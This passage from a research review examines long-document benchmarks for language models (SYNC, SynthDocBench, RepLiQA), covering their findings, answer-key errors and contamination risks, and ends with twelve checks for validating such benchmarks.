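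SYNC removes this ambiguity by using the same text for three tasks: finding a detail, following a chain of connections, and answering a question that depends on the whole text. The texts cover several domains, including networks and translation. Cao and colleagues tested 14 models and found substantial drops on the harder tasks. Longer or more confusing input cannot explain these drops. They may still reflect trouble with reasoning more than with reading, because the questions about the whole text require several steps.

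Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) designed *SynthDocBench* to vary length, layout and question type separately. A language model wrote 200 illustrated reports, averaging 51 pages and 17 charts each. The tested models saw only images of the pages. The researchers kept a hidden list of each chart's values as the truth record. They chose layouts partly at random so that a report's topic would not determine its appearance.

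Seven of the eight models did worst on questions that combined a chart with text elsewhere in the report. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, answered 63% of these correctly, compared with 76% of questions about charts and 79% of questions that combined several pieces of evidence.

The most informative comparison changed only the form of the input, giving GPT-4o extracted text instead of page images. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 80% on questions with several pieces of evidence, but fell from 46% to 30% on chart questions, since many values appear only in the charts. On the questions with several pieces of evidence, GPT-4o could evidently do most of the reasoning but had trouble reading the page images.

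The evidence on length is much weaker. Verma and colleagues list decline with length among their main findings in the abstract, but in their conclusion they describe a decline with the complexity of the evidence instead. Their reports are also poorly suited to testing the effect of length, because they range from 24 to 91 pages but all have between about 17,000 and 25,000 words. A report with more pages therefore often has about the same amount of text in a more spacious layout.

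Where a chart appears in a report seems to matter for some models. Qwen3.5-VL-122B correctly answered 82% of questions about charts in the first third of a report and 64% in the middle third. Four other models also scored lowest on the middle third, but GPT-5.4 dropped by only two points, which could be chance. The charts and questions differ from one third to the next, so even the large drop may not be due to position. Testing the same chart in different places in the same report could settle this.

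The number of pages in each image, an incidental setting, made more difference than any of these factors. Verma and colleagues normally joined five pages into each image. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o both scored 37% with one page per image, but with ten pages Gemini scored 79% and GPT-4o 35%. Gemini's large lead in the main results therefore depends on how the pages were prepared. Verma and colleagues also suspect that their charts, which they made with common web software, may resemble those in Gemini's training data.

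SynthDocBench's answer key is good but not perfect. Two of the researchers checked 100 questions and removed four because it was unclear what the questions referred to. If the same rate applies to the roughly 1,700 unchecked questions, nearly 70 faulty ones remain.

### Invented documents written by people

Paying people to invent the documents avoids both templates and the habits of a particular language model. For *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), a contractor employed 80 to 90 writers to produce 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events. The documents include news stories, company policies and local folklore, and average about 970 words.

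Other workers wrote five questions per document from an automatic summary, without seeing the document. Another group answered the questions from the full text and marked the paragraph containing the answer. About a fifth of the questions had no answer in the document. This was intentional, since people working from a summary will naturally ask about things the document leaves out.

The method is affordable on a small scale. The workers received 620 rupees per document in total, or about seven dollars, and spent 1 to 1.5 hours on each. Filling a 100,000-token context window would take about 77 documents and less than $600 in wages, excluding the contractor's charges. But the writers worked on separate documents, so a set of 77 would have few of the connections found among a company's files.

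An answer key written by people can still be wrong. The workers who wrote answers were paid the same for marking a question unanswerable as for finding its answer, which gave them a reason to stop searching early. A separate group checked the work and at first rejected 5% to 10% of it. Monteiro and colleagues reviewed some samples but otherwise had to rely on the contractor's account of how its staff worked.

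Monteiro and colleagues compared RepLiQA with TriviaQA, an older set of questions about real facts, many of which models probably learned in training. All the models they compared did better on TriviaQA, which they take as a sign that models rely on memory rather than on the supplied document. That is plausible, but the documents and questions also differ, so RepLiQA may just be harder. A better comparison would replace the names and facts in the TriviaQA documents with invented ones and leave everything else the same.

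Monteiro and colleagues released the documents in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 to delay contamination. All five parts are now public, and newer models may have been trained on them. Replacing the documents would mean hiring writers again.

### Checks for builders and readers

Each of these checks can detect a particular fault. They are in the order a builder would need them, and a reader can look for them in a published benchmark.

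1. Have people compare a random sample of the record with the documents, and publish the error rate. This detects facts that the writer left out or changed.
2. Search the whole collection for further copies of each fact and for statements that contradict it, using several search methods. This detects unrecorded evidence, which would cost a perfect system marks.
3. Give strong models only the gold documents. If they still fail, the question may be unclear or the evidence incomplete.
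4. Ask the questions without any documents, as the makers of WildTrace did. Correct answers point to memory or lucky guesses.
5. Remove each piece of evidence in turn. If a model still answers correctly, the question needs less evidence than its makers intended.
6. Measure how many words each question shares with its evidence, and try a plain keyword search. A high success rate reveals questions that a system can answer by matching words.
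7. Have another person or model rewrite the documents without changing the facts. A change in the ranking reveals an advantage that depends on the writing, such as a model's familiarity with its own style.
8. Keep the questions and evidence the same while adding text. If accuracy falls only when the evidence grows too, the extra work is to blame and not the length.
9. Score a dummy system that always replies "I don't know", and another that receives random documents. High scores reveal marking rules that reward empty answers, or facts repeated so often that a system hardly needs to search.
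10. Have people and a judge from another company mark a sample of the answers again. This detects a judge that is too lenient or favours related models.
11. Count the unfinished answers, and repeat part of the test with different output limits and input formats. This detects rankings that depend on the testers' settings.
12. Keep some templates and question patterns private, and compare new models' scores on the private and public parts. A model that improves mainly on the public part has probably trained on similar tasks.
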